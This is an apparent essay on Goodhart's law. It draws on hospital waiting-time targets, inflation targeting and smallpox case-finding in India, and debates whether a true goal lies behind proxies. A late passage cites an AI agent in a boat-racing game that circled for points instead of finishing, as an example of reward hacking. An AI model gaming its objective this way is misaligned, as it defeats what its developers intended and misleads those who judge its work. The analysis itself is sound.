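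Physical instruments can disturb what they measure, which engineers call the *loading effect*. Suppose two resistors of 10,000 ohms each divide the voltage of a 10-volt battery, so that each has 5 volts across it. If an engineer connects a poor voltmeter, with a resistance of 10,000 ohms, across one of them, the combined resistance of that half falls to 5,000 ohms and its voltage to 3.33. The meter correctly shows the voltage while it is connected, but the engineer wanted the voltage without it. Anyone who knows the resistances can calculate that this is 5 volts.

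Mari and Ruffini argue that a similar effect occurs in social measurement, where it is much harder to correct. Employees may change their behaviour when they know it is being evaluated, but the size of the change depends on so many things about each person that it is hard to predict. If every pupil gained 20 points from drilling, an examiner could subtract 20 from each score. When some gain 40 points and others none, the examiner cannot even rank the pupils correctly from their scores.

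They give three conditions for this kind of reaction. The measured party must know about the measurement, be able to change in response, and have an interest in doing so. Under their amended law, a quantity that becomes a target stops being a good one to measure if the measured object reacts in this way. The air in a heated room meets none of the conditions, so the thermostat is no longer a counterexample.

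The amendment still covers too much. The worker in the first row of the first table knows about the measure, can respond to it and gains by doing so. The worker goes from no effort to one unit on each task, as the employer wanted, and the measure is as good as before. In a comment on Kaj_Sotala's post, betulaster described a similar case, in which he or she confessed to a professor to studying only for the exam. The professor replied that the only way to cheat on a well-designed exam takes enough intelligence to pass it fairly. Reactions do harm when the easiest way to raise the measure does not serve the goal, which means the measure was distorted to begin with.

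A target also doesn't need anyone's awareness to fail. Suppose a thermostat next to a radiator in the hall keeps the hall at 20 degrees while the bedrooms stay at 14. The thermometer is accurate and nothing is trying to manipulate its reading, but the family is cold. Mari and Ruffini could fairly answer that the thermostat still measures the hall's temperature well. Their law concerns whether a number accurately describes a quantity, while the family objects that the thermostat controls the wrong quantity. Similarly, the drilled class's score of 100 is a failed measurement only if the test was supposed to measure knowledge of the whole course.

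### Whether every decision rests on a measurement

The employer, the examiner and the thermostat all act on readings. In *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*, a 2019 post, Gordon Seidoh Worley argues that everyone who makes a choice does the same, because people choose between options according to how good they appear. Appearances contain errors, so the option that looks best will usually disappoint, like the top-scoring health interventions in Neyman's example. Worley thinks aiming at the goal directly would not help, because people have only observations to go on.

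Commenting on Kaj_Sotala's post a year later, Worley said that readers of the earlier post had been confused about how essential measuring is to doing anything. If measuring is part of every action, the two readings of Goodhart's law seem to become the same, because every proxy would be a measure of some kind and every mismatch between a proxy and a goal would be a failure of measurement.

Several readers of the 2019 post objected that the argument proves too little. One pointed out that the same curse applies to buying apples at a grocery store, so it doesn't necessarily lead to terrible results. Another imagined a machine that could judge which of two options was better without estimating the value of either. Its results could never fall short of its estimates, because it made none, yet it would make the same choices as a machine whose results regularly fell short of its estimates. Worley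 suspected that something like the curse would affect the first machine too, but did not know of a proof.

The thermostat also counts against the idea that acting on an imperfect observation must eventually lead to disaster. If its thermometer reads half a degree too high, the room will stay half a degree too cool, and the error will not grow. A third reader accepted that nobody observes the world directly, but thought people could keep that problem small. That would still leave the separate task of making measured goals match true ones, which is hard for other reasons.

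In the discussion under Kaj_Sotala's post, Abram Demski, another writer on AI alignment, responded to Worley's definition of optimisation as anything that involves a feedback loop. Demski wrote that feedback loops seem to need an observable target, whereas "optimization can have non-measurable targets." An agent might steer towards a flourishing galactic civilisation in the distant future. It might even do so by following a fixed policy, without checking its progress or forming a picture of the result.

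Worley accepted such cases as optimisation and said that a feedback loop was only the closest general model available. This concedes the point about definitions, but the claim about observation can still hold, because an agent with a distant goal may still need observations to pursue it. Elsewhere in the thread, Demski agreed with Brendan Long that Goodhart's law is more specifically about measurable proxies, but added that proxies in general also have a Goodhart problem.

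Demski's reply does establish that people can use observations as evidence without making them the target. Suppose a woman of seventy plants an oak so that her great-grandchildren can sit in its shade. She can measure the soil and the distance from the house, but she will never measure the shade. Worley could correctly say that her beliefs about oaks come from observations and may be mistaken. But if she hears that a disease is killing the oaks in her valley, she will plant a lime tree instead because she wants shade, whereas a gardener who is paid for each oak will still plant the oak.

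Worley's argument is more persuasive about the person who pays the gardener. Someone acting for herself can aim for shade she will never see, but someone who pays another person for results has to pay for something they can both check. It is much easier to count oaks than to verify shade that will not exist for decades.

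## Targets set on the outcome itself

Sometimes people can measure what they want directly. A health ministry that wants to eliminate smallpox can count smallpox cases, and a central bank that wants low inflation can measure how fast prices are rising. On the mismatch reading, Goodhart's law depends on a gap between target and goal, so it should not apply in these cases.

The writer Dan Davies argues in a newsletter post, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, that Goodhart's law concerns intermediate indicators such as the money supply, which managers use because they have tended to move with something more important. Smallpox cases and consumer price inflation are outputs, and he writes that outputs are "not proxies for anything and they can't be gamed". He regards difficulty in recording an output accurately as a different problem. He was more cautious in the earlier *goodhart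 as epistemologist*. There he advised people to set targets on what they care about, even if a related quantity is much easier to measure, but added that this doesn't guarantee success, because gaming is a much wider problem than Goodhart's law.

A reader replied under the later post that people can count only the smallpox cases that somebody has detected or reported. Officials could lower the number of detected cases by testing less, and the number of reported cases by threatening the people who report them. Brendan Long's imaginary charity did much the same with COVID-19.

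Davies would presumably call the result a recording error, but some recording errors exist only because of the target. Suppose a country has 100,000 infections a year and health workers report a tenth of them. If reports fall from 10,000 to 5,000 while health workers still report a tenth, infections have halved. The count is far too low but still a good guide to progress. Now suppose the government threatens to dismiss health workers in districts with many cases, and they start to report only a twentieth. Reports again fall to 5,000, but the number of infections hasn't changed. The count became a worse measure because it became a target, which is what most people now mean by Goodhart's law.

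Davies's claim could also become true by definition, because whenever a target backfires, somebody can say afterwards that it was never quite what people wanted. A fair test needs cases in which the aim was reasonably clear beforehand, and it has to distinguish false records from accurate records of the wrong thing. It also has to consider who kept the records, since health workers can hide cases only if nobody else is looking for them.

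### Star ratings for English hospitals

Patients want short waits for their own sake, so by Davies's standard waiting time looks like an output. In the early 2000s the British government pressed English hospitals hard to reduce it. In 2001 the Department of Health began publishing an annual star rating for each public health care organisation, which condensed about 50 kinds of target into one score (Bevan and Hood 2006, *What's Measured Is What Matters*). Managers of organisations that did badly risked public shaming and dismissal.

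Recorded waits fell quickly. At the end of March 2003, English hospitals reported virtually nobody waiting more than 12 months for a planned admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, 10, 16 and 22 per cent of patients on the lists had waited that long. English ambulance services had a target from 1996 of reaching 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 per cent. In 2002–03, when the target first counted towards their star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70 per cent.

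Some of the improvement was false. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to less than eight minutes. In one suspect pattern, many responses were recorded at eight minutes and far fewer just after, whereas accurate records would have shown a gradual decline. A service that reached 70 of its 100 urgent callers in time could meet the target by altering five records. Services also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening, and the share of emergency calls they put in that category ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50.

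Auditors found similar problems in hospitals. In 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. The following year the Audit Commission spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

Other failures involved no false records. One large hospital met its waiting target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. This caused at least 25 patients to lose their sight over two years. Accurate, honest records would still have shown the hospital meeting its target. Difficulty of measurement does not explain why the target left out follow-ups, because a hospital can record late follow-ups almost as easily as late first appointments.

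The ratings captured so little about the quality of treatment partly because quality was hard to measure. Bevan and Hood note that measuring effectiveness required new data that were costly and hard to collect. Ministers promised that from 2004 they would publish death rates adjusted for how ill the patients were. They failed to do so, even though adult heart surgery was one of the few areas in which statisticians could calculate such rates. Another study that Bevan and Hood cite found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult critical care.

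Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the improvement was real. Nobody systematically audited the data, much of which came from the organisations being assessed, and evidence of gaming emerged largely by chance. The studies they quote found gaming in 7 to 33 per cent of organisations.

Later research suggests that the policy did shorten waits. *You Don’t Always Get What You Want*, a summary by the health-economics research organisation OHE, reports that Carol Propper and colleagues found this effect by comparing England with Scotland. It also describes a study of 161 trusts by Elkomy and Cookson, in which shorter average waits went with more readmissions within 28 days. Some hospitals may have freed beds by sending patients home too early. But shorter waits also went with larger patient-reported health gains.

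### Four hours in the emergency department

Researchers disagree most about the target that patients should spend no more than four hours in an emergency department. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004, although more people were coming. Officially, 96 per cent of patients left within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey said they had. The 19-point gap is large enough to cast doubt on the records, but it doesn't measure cheating, because people misjudge time, especially when they are ill.

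Bevan and Hood list several ways hospitals met the target without improving care. Some made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Some cancelled operations during the weeks when performance counted. Under a related target, no patient was supposed to wait more than 12 hours for a bed after an emergency admission, and staff met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

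Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, looked for such effects in data from all 155 hospital trusts in England. They distinguished effort substitution, in which staff put less effort into unmeasured work, from gaming, which they defined as making measured performance look better when it is not. They found no evidence of any of the harmful effects other writers had predicted, and waits improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006.

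The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Bevan and Hood collected reports of particular abuses across many targets up to 2004, while Kelman and Friedman looked for general effects of one target in a slightly later period. An abuse in a minority of hospitals could be serious for the patients there without showing up nationally.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found both distortion and benefit in records of visits between 2011 and 2013. By then, a hospital that missed the overall target in a given week could pay about $300 for each patient who stayed too long, roughly twice what it earned for treating one. Departures spiked very sharply at four hours. The researchers estimated how lengths of stay would have been distributed without the target, and concluded that the target shortened affected patients' stays by 19 minutes, or 8 per cent. Doctors also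 ordered more tests and admitted more patients to wards. The extra admissions used so little hospital care that they seem to have been placeholders, made to meet the target.

Even so, Gruber and colleagues estimate that the target reduced deaths within 30 days by 14 per cent among affected patients. Both the reduction in deaths and the time saved varied with how ill patients were. The reduction in deaths did not vary with how crowded the wards were, although crowding affected how many extra patients doctors admitted. The researchers infer that the shorter waits saved lives and the extra admissions did not.

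If they are right, many of the recorded times must have been true, because recording a false time does not get a patient treated sooner. Their estimate assumes that the patients staff hurried through were otherwise like the rest, and the researchers could check this only against characteristics in the records. But a systematic review cited in *National targets, process transformation and local consequences in an NHS emergency department* found that the target had not consistently improved clinical outcomes.

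Hospitals clearly could not record whatever waiting times they liked. In 2010 the government lowered the share of stays that had to end within four hours from 98 to 95 per cent. According to *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?*, hospitals nationally still recorded an average of 1.1 million stays of more than four hours a year between 2011–12 and 2015–16, and from July 2015 they missed even the easier target.

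Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, found a way to detect some of the false times. New Zealand introduced a six-hour target in 2009. Among patients with a recorded stay of 360 to 369 minutes, about 10 per cent should have left at exactly 360 minutes, just in time to meet the target. At one hospital in 2011, 24 per cent were recorded as leaving at that minute.

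Tenbensel and colleagues found signs of gaming at all four hospitals they studied. They attribute the opportunity to the lack of any independent check on recorded times. Gaming increased after the hospitals had made real improvements. Staff may have turned to it when further improvements became too hard to make. If so, the target was helpful at first but harmful later.

### Inflation after it became the target

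Central banks switched from targeting intermediate indicators, such as the money supply, to targeting the outcome itself, inflation. Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, recalls in a conference paper, *Inflation Targets* (2024), that policymakers lost faith in intermediate targets during the 1980s because their relationship with inflation was unstable. New Zealand adopted an inflation target in 1990, and Canada, the United Kingdom and Sweden followed over the next three years. In King's judgement, central banks kept inflation close to target for almost thirty years, until it surged after 2020.

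That record would mean little if the official index had stopped reflecting what people pay, and the evidence that it didn't is mostly indirect. Stephen Poloz, then governor of the Bank of Canada, told members of parliament that more sophisticated measures sometimes differ a little from the consumer price index but on average show "roughly the same thing", according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Poloz was defending his own bank's target, and the other measures may draw on many of the same prices, so comparing them with the index would be more likely to reveal a bad formula than false data.

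The surge provides some evidence too, because the official indices showed it when central banks missed their targets badly. A central bank is accountable for the index, but a separate statistics agency usually compiles it. A commenter under *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* pointed out that there would be obvious problems if the bank did both. A hospital can improve its recorded waiting times by changing an entry in its own computer, whereas a central bank that wants a lower index has to slow the rise in prices.

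An accurate index can still be the wrong one to target. *Inflation Targeting* (2015), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, considers replacing consumer prices with the prices of goods and services that countries do not trade with each other. The bank would then be responsible only for prices it can influence. Suppose non-traded items make up 70 per cent of household spending and their prices rise by 2 per cent, while other prices rise by 10 per cent because of an oil shock. Consumer prices then rise by 4.4 per cent. To meet a 2 per cent target for consumer prices that year, the bank would have to make non-traded prices fall by about 1.4 per cent, which would probably put many people out of work. If the 2 per cent target were for non-traded prices, the bank would be exactly on target, although households' costs had risen by 4.4 per cent. Even perfect price data would not settle which of these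 two targets the bank should choose.

Central banks have kept consumer prices as the target and applied it loosely. King explains that after a shock like this they bring inflation back gradually to avoid large swings in output, a second aim that the target leaves out. He also reports that target ranges caused confusion, because it was unclear whether 2.9 per cent was as acceptable as 2, or how it differed from 3.1. Banks moved towards a single figure, and politicians and the public judged them on average inflation over several years. A bank judged this way gains little by getting just under a line, unlike a hospital that records a stay as 3 hours 59 minutes.

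It is harder to tell whether the target led central banks to neglect employment. CLU CERF's *Goodhart's Law and Monetary Policy*, from a Californian forecasting centre, calls an explicit inflation target an "antidote" to Goodhart's law for the European Central Bank, whose mandate is low and stable inflation. The US Federal Reserve must also promote full employment, and some economists feared that publishing an inflation target would make it seem to neglect that goal. In Canada, according to the Financial Post's *Inflation targeting ain’t broke so let’s not fix it*, unemployment averaged 7.6 per cent before inflation targeting and 7.3 per cent during it, excluding the pandemic. So much else changed between the two periods that the comparison can rule out only a very large loss of jobs from targeting.

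### Looking for smallpox in India

Davies's other example, smallpox, is less favourable to him than he suggests. India's first national campaign, which began in 1962, aimed to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the population and did not set a target for cases. *India and the Himalayan Area*, a chapter in the official history of smallpox eradication, describes an outbreak of 346 cases in New Delhi that winter and spring, in an area where the number of vaccinations already exceeded 80 per cent of the population. Surveys in 18 areas then found that vaccinators had reached only 63 per cent of people. Since 86 per cent of those vaccinations had worked, the campaign had protected only 54 per cent of people.

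Some of the records were false. Surveyors in other states found that vaccinators had listed people who had been dead for as long as a year as just successfully revaccinated. The more basic problem, according to the history, was that vaccinators kept returning to the people easiest to reach. They vaccinated some schoolchildren as often as every six months, while missing younger children and the poorest families, who caught smallpox most. Even an honest count of vaccinations would have included all of these repeat doses.

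The count of smallpox cases was no better than this intermediate indicator, which Davies would expect to fail. Villagers hid cases to avoid a painful vaccination or a forced stay in a crowded hospital. Health officials often kept quiet about cases they knew of, because many supervisors took any outbreak as proof that staff had neglected vaccination and deserved punishment. In 1967 a joint Indian and WHO team estimated that officials were reporting no more than a tenth of all cases. Fear was only one reason. Many villages sent in no reports at all, and Punjab's records contained 1,370 cases when the national office had received reports of only 273. Nobody knows how much of the shortfall came from pressure and how much from bad administration.

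In 1973 the campaign's leaders stopped relying on reports and sent people to look for cases. They planned to use more than 100,000 local health workers. Each would visit one village or part of a town a day and finish a search within 7 to 10 days. Searchers carried a card with a picture of the disease and asked about suspected cases in the previous two months. They questioned village leaders, watchmen, teachers, pupils and people in markets and tea shops, and visited houses in every part of the village, including the poorest. A physician then checked the diagnosis.

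Other people checked the searchers. Supervisors visited villages at random, medical officers made their own assessments, and after each search a state team was supposed to check 100 villages, 10 markets and 30 schools. The checkers chose the most remote villages, reasoning that if the work was good there it was probably good elsewhere.

*India and the Himalayan Area* records that officials in the state of Uttar Pradesh had reported 354 cases in the week before the October search, and the search found 5,989. The searchers asked about two months rather than one week, but officials had reported only 1,398 cases in August and September combined. Even the search figure was too low, because the searchers had missed whole areas.

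India reported 27,407 smallpox cases in 1972, 88,114 in 1973 and 188,003 in 1974. Some of the increase was probably real, but reporting had also become far more complete, which made the eradication campaign look worse. A minister who judged staff by the annual total would have punished them in 1974, the year before they succeeded, with the last case occurring in May 1975.

Smallpox is also hard to hide for long. An unreported case can infect other people, and the resulting outbreak may expose the false record, as happened in New Delhi. Altering a hospital waiting time has no similar effect that would expose it. The searches took health workers away from their other duties for a week or more at a time, which no count of smallpox cases could include. But the disease killed at least a fifth of the people who caught it in India, so few would have thought the disruption too great.

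### How the two readings fit the cases

| Target | What people wanted | What the record counted | Who kept the record | Where the failure lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance response times | Fast help in emergencies | Urgent calls reached within eight minutes | Ambulance services | Mainly the count |
| Waits for planned admission | Prompt, good treatment | Time on the waiting list | Hospitals | The count at some trusts, perhaps early discharges at others |
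| New eye appointments | Timely care for all eye patients | Waits for first appointments | The hospital | Neglect of follow-ups |
| Four-hour target | Prompt, good emergency care | Time from arrival to departure | Hospitals | Some false times and needless admissions, but probably a net benefit |
| Inflation | Stable prices without needless unemployment | Consumer price index | Usually a statistics agency | No clear failure in the count, and no clear neglect |
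| Vaccinations in India | A protected population | Vaccinations given | Vaccinators | Partly the count, mainly neglect of people who were hard to reach |
| Smallpox cases before 1973 | No smallpox | Cases reported | Local health officials | The count |
| Smallpox cases from 1973 | No smallpox | Cases found by searchers | Searchers, with several layers of checks | Nowhere obvious |

The measurability reading explains the "corrected" ambulance times and the unreported smallpox well. In both cases people had chosen a sensible target, and a complete and honest count would have prevented the failure. The mismatch reading covers these cases only if the *reported* number is the proxy and the true number is the goal. That description is fair, but the gap between proxy and goal is then only a failure to record the true number, so the two readings agree.

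The eye patients and the revaccinated schoolchildren fit only the mismatch reading. More accurate records of first appointments or vaccinations would not have helped the patients whose follow-ups were late or the people who went unvaccinated. These failures were also not very hard to measure, since the hospital could have counted its late follow-ups, and a modest survey was enough to show how many people the vaccinators had missed.

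Davies's prediction holds, but more narrowly than he states it. Making the outcome the target worked for smallpox because people outside the local health service had begun checking the count and hardly anyone wanted anything else from the campaign. Inflation comes close, though central banks have had to treat the target flexibly to protect output. Waiting times met neither condition, because hospitals kept their own records and patients wanted treatment to be good as well as quick.

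Neither reading explains why the four-hour target seems to have saved lives even though hospitals were gaming it. Both describe how a target can diverge from a goal, but the result for patients also depends on how bad things were beforehand. Neth makes the same point about proxies in general with the condition of Actual Balance. If emergency patients were waiting dangerously long before the target, shortening their waits could do more good than the placeholder admissions did harm.

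## Whether there is a true goal behind the proxies

Patients in English emergency departments wanted prompt, good care. That phrase is clear enough to show that a trolley in a hallway is not a bed, but it doesn't specify how many minutes of waiting are worth one missed diagnosis, or whether a frightened patient with a sprain should go ahead of a calm one with a fracture. If nobody could ever fill in these details, it is unclear what the four-hour target was a proxy for.

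Doubt about whether there is a true goal behind the proxies threatens both readings of Goodhart's law. The mismatch reading compares a proxy with a goal, so it seems to need a goal, and Brendan Long's measurability reading needs a well-defined one.

### From case counts to something vaguer

Long offered reducing actual COVID-19 cases as an example of a well-defined goal. Kaj_Sotala replied that this was probably a means to something else, such as preventing deaths or helping society. A charity could achieve each narrower aim and still fail at the wider one behind it.

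A charity that wants fewer infections, not just fewer reported cases, could achieve this by locking everyone indoors for years. If it wants fewer COVID-19 deaths, it could also take doctors away from cancer wards. Aiming for fewer deaths from any cause would rule that out, but it would treat a year on a ventilator as equal to a year of health. The goal of "helping society" rules out all of these, but only because it is vague enough to exclude whatever anyone objects to.

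The broader the aim, the harder it is to define. Clerks can count reported cases and epidemiologists can estimate infections, but nobody knows how to measure how much something helps society. Kaj_Sotala concluded that anyone who goes back far enough will probably reach "something that isn't well defined anymore". On this view the chain ends, but not in the kind of goal Long described. Long's requirement that the method pass a filter in his own brain would rule out locking everyone indoors, but only by moving the undefined part of the goal into the filter.

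In the same discussion, Abram Demski argued more generally that someone who writes down a "true goal" and a proxy for it has "probably actually written down two different proxies of differing quality." That person can keep writing better proxies, or give up and manage without a written formula. Demski conceded that nostalgebraist had no good way to convince people of this and was mostly just saying something true.

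Demski allows that the two aims differ in quality even if both are proxies. The commenter betulaster added that even if your supposed true goal is a proxy, it need not be vulnerable to Goodhart's law if it is well chosen. A donor who wants fewer infections, and funds only vaccines and ventilation, may never face a situation in which reducing infections differs from helping society.

### From unwritten to nonexistent

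Proponents of the no-true-goal thesis observe that people can satisfy any stated goal in some way that its author would reject. They infer that every stated goal must be a proxy for something else, and conclude that there is no true goal.

The conclusion follows only if a goal must be something a person can state. Native speakers of English say "a big red bus" and find "a red big bus" odd. Few can state the rule, and any short rule they suggest will have exceptions that they will recognise when they hear them. This is evidence that they are following something their stated rule doesn't capture. Likewise, a donor who is horrified by the idea of locking everyone indoors reveals something about what he wanted that he never mentioned.

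Neth describes a similar pattern in arguments about machine intelligence. People propose a test, such as playing chess, and then reject it once a machine passes. Others accuse them of moving the goalposts. Neth thinks rejecting the test is often reasonable, because it was only a proxy for intelligence. When a machine passed without general intelligence, people could see what was wrong with the test without having a definition of intelligence.

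But someone who can reject any test after seeing the result can always claim that it missed the true goal. Rejecting a result is better evidence that the goal already existed if the person would have rejected it when asked beforehand, and if others who share the goal agree. Most donors would have rejected locking everyone indoors, and would agree with each other about it. It is less clear that they would have agreed beforehand on whether to save ten people aged 80 or four people aged 30.

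Charlie Steiner, another commenter under Kaj_Sotala's post, suggested that people can condemn a plan without a complete standard because they have "a sort of useful insanity", which lets them expect a strategy to go badly without working out its consequences. They rely on a rough sense of how such strategies turn out, and on rules of thumb about when to trust that sense. If so, some of their objections may be predictions about the plan and not evidence of a hidden goal.

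The fact that people can keep improving their statements of a goal also doesn't prove that there is a final one. The numbers 3.1, 3.14 and 3.141 get closer and closer to π, while the numbers 1, 2 and 3 keep increasing with no largest number to approach. Similarly, a series of better and better goals might approach a true goal that nobody can finish writing down, or it might continue forever without there being a best goal.

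In a 2010 discussion of Goodhart's law, one writer described superiors as wanting an undefined goal. Another replied that this cannot be literally true. People with a completely undefined goal would be indifferent between all outcomes or would choose what to want at random, and neither is usually true of managers. More likely, the goal is hard to put into words. A restaurant owner may recognise good service on sight but only be able to tell a new waiter to be "attentive".

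The same reply also mentioned that a goal may be hard to commit to or expensive to measure. A university might describe good teaching and promise to reward it, while its lecturers suspect that it will promote whoever brings in the largest grants. If it instead promises to promote people according to student ratings, the lecturers can check whether it did.

Of these reasons for using a proxy, only expense is a problem of measurement. The restaurant owner could watch every table and still not know how to instruct the waiter. The university could observe every lecture without making its promise more credible. Both have a definite goal and adopt a proxy for a reason other than difficulty of measurement, which counts against the measurability reading.

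The reply rules out only a goal that settles no comparisons. An indefinite goal more plausibly settles some and leaves others open. The restaurant owner may be certain that waiters should not ignore customers, yet have no view on whether they should interrupt a conversation to refill a glass.

### Complicated or incoherent

The commenter Dagon accepted that people have true goals but thought such a goal might have millions or billions of terms, be only partly specified and be partly hidden from introspection. David Manheim objected, also under Kaj_Sotala's post, that calling a goal too complex to understand implies that it is coherent. He did not think individuals' goals were coherent, and was certain that groups' goals were not.

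It is easier to show this for groups. Suppose three school governors are deciding whether to spend some money on music, sport or science.

| Governor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Music | Sport | Science |
| Ben | Sport | Science | Music |
| Cora | Science | Music | Sport |

Of the school's three governors, Ann and Cora prefer music to sport, Ann and Ben prefer sport to science, and Ben and Cora prefer science to music. Whichever the school chooses, two governors would prefer the same alternative. Each governor's preferences are clear, so even a perfect survey would find this cycle. Manheim cites Arrow's theorem, according to which no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable-sounding conditions.

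The circle becomes a problem once the governors want a target. John and colleagues argue that anything that consistently picks the better of two options must rank them, and so can express its ranking as a single number. They acknowledge that not all goals can be described this way. If the governors give each option a score, the scores must contradict at least one of the three majorities, because three numbers cannot each be larger than the next in a circle. Measuring the governors' preferences more accurately would not remove the contradiction.

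Individuals can also contradict themselves. Suppose bet A is a 90 per cent chance of £10 and bet B is a 10 per cent chance of £90, so each pays £9 on average. A gambler chooses A when offered either bet, but asks £8 to sell A and £12 to sell B, as though B were better. Psychologists call this a preference reversal and have produced it in many experiments.

If the gambler will also buy at these prices, he can lose money without gaining anything. He starts with B, swaps it for A, sells A for £8 and buys B back for £12. He now has the same bet as before and £4 less.

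Consistent preferences alone would not give someone a goal worth having. Decision theorists have proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising some utility function. Neth points out that this gives very little guidance, because an AI system could satisfy the axioms and still kill everyone.

Dagon doubted that anyone could tell a chaotically complex goal from an incoherent one. No two decisions happen in exactly the same circumstances, so one can always explain an inconsistency by adding conditions. The gambler, for example, might value safety when choosing bets and large prizes when pricing them. Manheim replied that such a model would predict nothing. Demski agreed with Dagon that the distinction fails in borderline cases if people consider only behaviour, but said that they consider more than behaviour. For instance, we know that most people like food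 and sex, and can see that they do not always pursue them sensibly.

An agent's behaviour alone doesn't determine what its goal is. A chess player who gives away her queen may have wanted to win and blundered, or wanted to lose and played well. More generally, an agent that always picks the action scoring highest on some formula behaves exactly like one that always picks the action scoring lowest on the negative of that formula. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help much, because the two are almost equally simple. To infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, an observer has to assume something about how competently the agent pursues it.

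Some people who work on AI alignment conclude that humans have no true values to discover. To infer a person's values, an observer must decide which physical system counts as the person, what to do when the person says different things at different times, and how to extend the results to unfamiliar situations. Observers who make different reasonable decisions infer different values.

One reply is that these problems make it hard to find a good description of someone's values, but do not prove that no description would be good enough. This reply works for the chess player, who probably knows whether she wanted to win. It works less well for the gambler, who could examine his preferences for as long as he liked and still prefer A when choosing and B when setting a price.

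Maier, Maier and David raise both kinds of doubt in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which argues for limiting how hard developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. They write G for what a developer really wants and M for the training objective. They argue that human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many unusual cases unstated, so no developer can write G out in full, and M will differ from it. They add that people and cultures disagree about what truthfulness or ethical behaviour involves, and that even one person rarely has a coherent utility function.

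The two doubts have different consequences for Maier and colleagues' argument. If G exists but nobody can write it down, the discrepancy between M and G still exists. They need that discrepancy because they apply El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results, in which the outcome depends on how common extreme discrepancies are. Maier and colleagues argue that developers cannot know this in advance, and so cannot know when further optimisation will begin to do harm. But if G does not exist, neither does the discrepancy. To keep the argument, they would have to show that extreme discrepancies are common for every reasonable candidate for G.

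Neither doubt undermines their own example of a failure, in which an AI agent playing a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. The developers may have had no complete theory of what they wanted, but any plausible theory would have included finishing.

The danger of maximising a proxy is a loss of value by the standard of the goal. If the goal is indefinite, there may be no fact about whether anything was lost. So it doesn't follow that maximising a proxy is at least as dangerous without a definite goal as with one, though people sometimes reason this way to defend talk of a true goal as a generous assumption.

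### Failing to decide

Manheim thought that an incoherent goal was a separate problem from Goodhart's law. His example, under Kaj_Sotala's post, is a young child in a candy store who has a dollar and wants everything. No metric for choosing what to buy will make the child happy, and the child will throw a tantrum later whatever happens. The child's problem is incoherent desires rather than a wrong choice of goal. Until those desires change, Manheim wrote, the problem "isn't really Goodhart, it's just sucking at deciding what you want."

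He is right about this child, whose unhappiness has nothing to do with a proxy. But suppose her father tells her to get as many sweets as she can for the dollar, and she comes home with twenty cough drops. She could not decide between chocolate, liquorice and a lollipop, but she liked all three better than cough drops. Pursuing the target added a Goodhart failure to her existing indecision, because it left her worse off according to each of her conflicting wishes.

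If the governors reward whichever activity fills the most pages of the school's brochure, and the money goes on photographs of empty classrooms, all three will likewise think it wasted. They can agree on that even though their preferences among music, sport and science form a circle.

Manheim had earlier argued that unclear goals make people more vulnerable to bad metrics. In *Overpowered Metrics Eat Underspecified Goals*, an essay on the blog Ribbonfarm, he describes his own use of Twitter. He had no particular aim there, so he was drawn towards what he could count, such as followers and retweets. When he posted links to his work, adding a picture of an interesting quotation produced much more "engagement", but a closer look at the figures showed that people were clicking on the picture to read it, not following the link.

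He could not have fully explained what he wanted from Twitter, but he knew he posted the links so that people would read the work. That was enough for him to call the pictures counterproductive. He was less definite about snarky comments, which got retweets but brought little contact with the people he wanted to talk to.

The essay describes the same thing in growing companies. A start-up can manage for a while with a rough idea of its purpose. Once its founders no longer know everyone personally, it needs metrics to direct people, who then follow the metrics because they are more precise than the purpose. Manheim says this biases companies towards whatever is easy to measure. Ease of measurement therefore explains which proxy a company picks, but a clearer purpose could have protected the company even if measuring had been no easier.

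A goal can also be clear and then change. Demski wrote that there is nothing wrong with a formula that approximates your preferences, but that keeping it after they have changed creates a risk like Goodhart's law. Suppose a couple decide at 30 that they want a large house, and judge every job by its salary. At 45 they would rather have free time, but they still choose jobs by salary out of habit. They were never confused about what they wanted, and they measured salary correctly. Salary was a good proxy when they adopted it, but became a bad one because their goal changed.

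### Goals in evolution

The couple can at least consult their preferences. John and colleagues extend the idea of proxy failure to cases where perhaps nobody has a goal in mind. They define a *regulator* as anything with an apparent goal that rewards or selects others according to a proxy. Peahens that choose mates by their tails are regulators. The tail is the proxy, and the goal is fit offspring.

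A peahen may act as if she were trying to have fit offspring without having any such aim. Biologists attribute the goal to her because it explains her behavior efficiently. Braganza told the University of Bonn that peacocks do not deliberately cheat when peahens judge them, but the same inflation occurs, with tails growing until the disadvantages outweigh the advantages in attracting a mate.

Whether a proxy has failed can depend on whose goal one considers, as newborn opossums show. An early researcher observed 18 of them competing for 13 teats. John and colleagues suggest that mothers in effect use this race to select healthy young, since the slowest die. But the newborns have evolved exceptionally strong forearms, and a weak infant that puts its growth into its arms can beat a healthier one that grows evenly. The race has become a worse way for the mother to select healthy young, but the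 weak infant has survived.

Even for one animal, whether a proxy has failed can depend on how one describes the goal. Suppose that a short-tailed peacock has an 80 per cent chance of surviving to breed and would then father 10 chicks, while a long-tailed one has a 50 per cent chance and would father 30. A peahen that mates with a long-tailed male will tend to have long-tailed sons. Her preference for long tails has failed if the goal is sons that survive, but it has succeeded if the goal is grandchicks, because each long-tailed son gives her 15 on average, compared with 8 from each short-tailed son. This is the logic of what biologists call runaway selection, in which a female who doesn't share the common preference has sons that other females reject.

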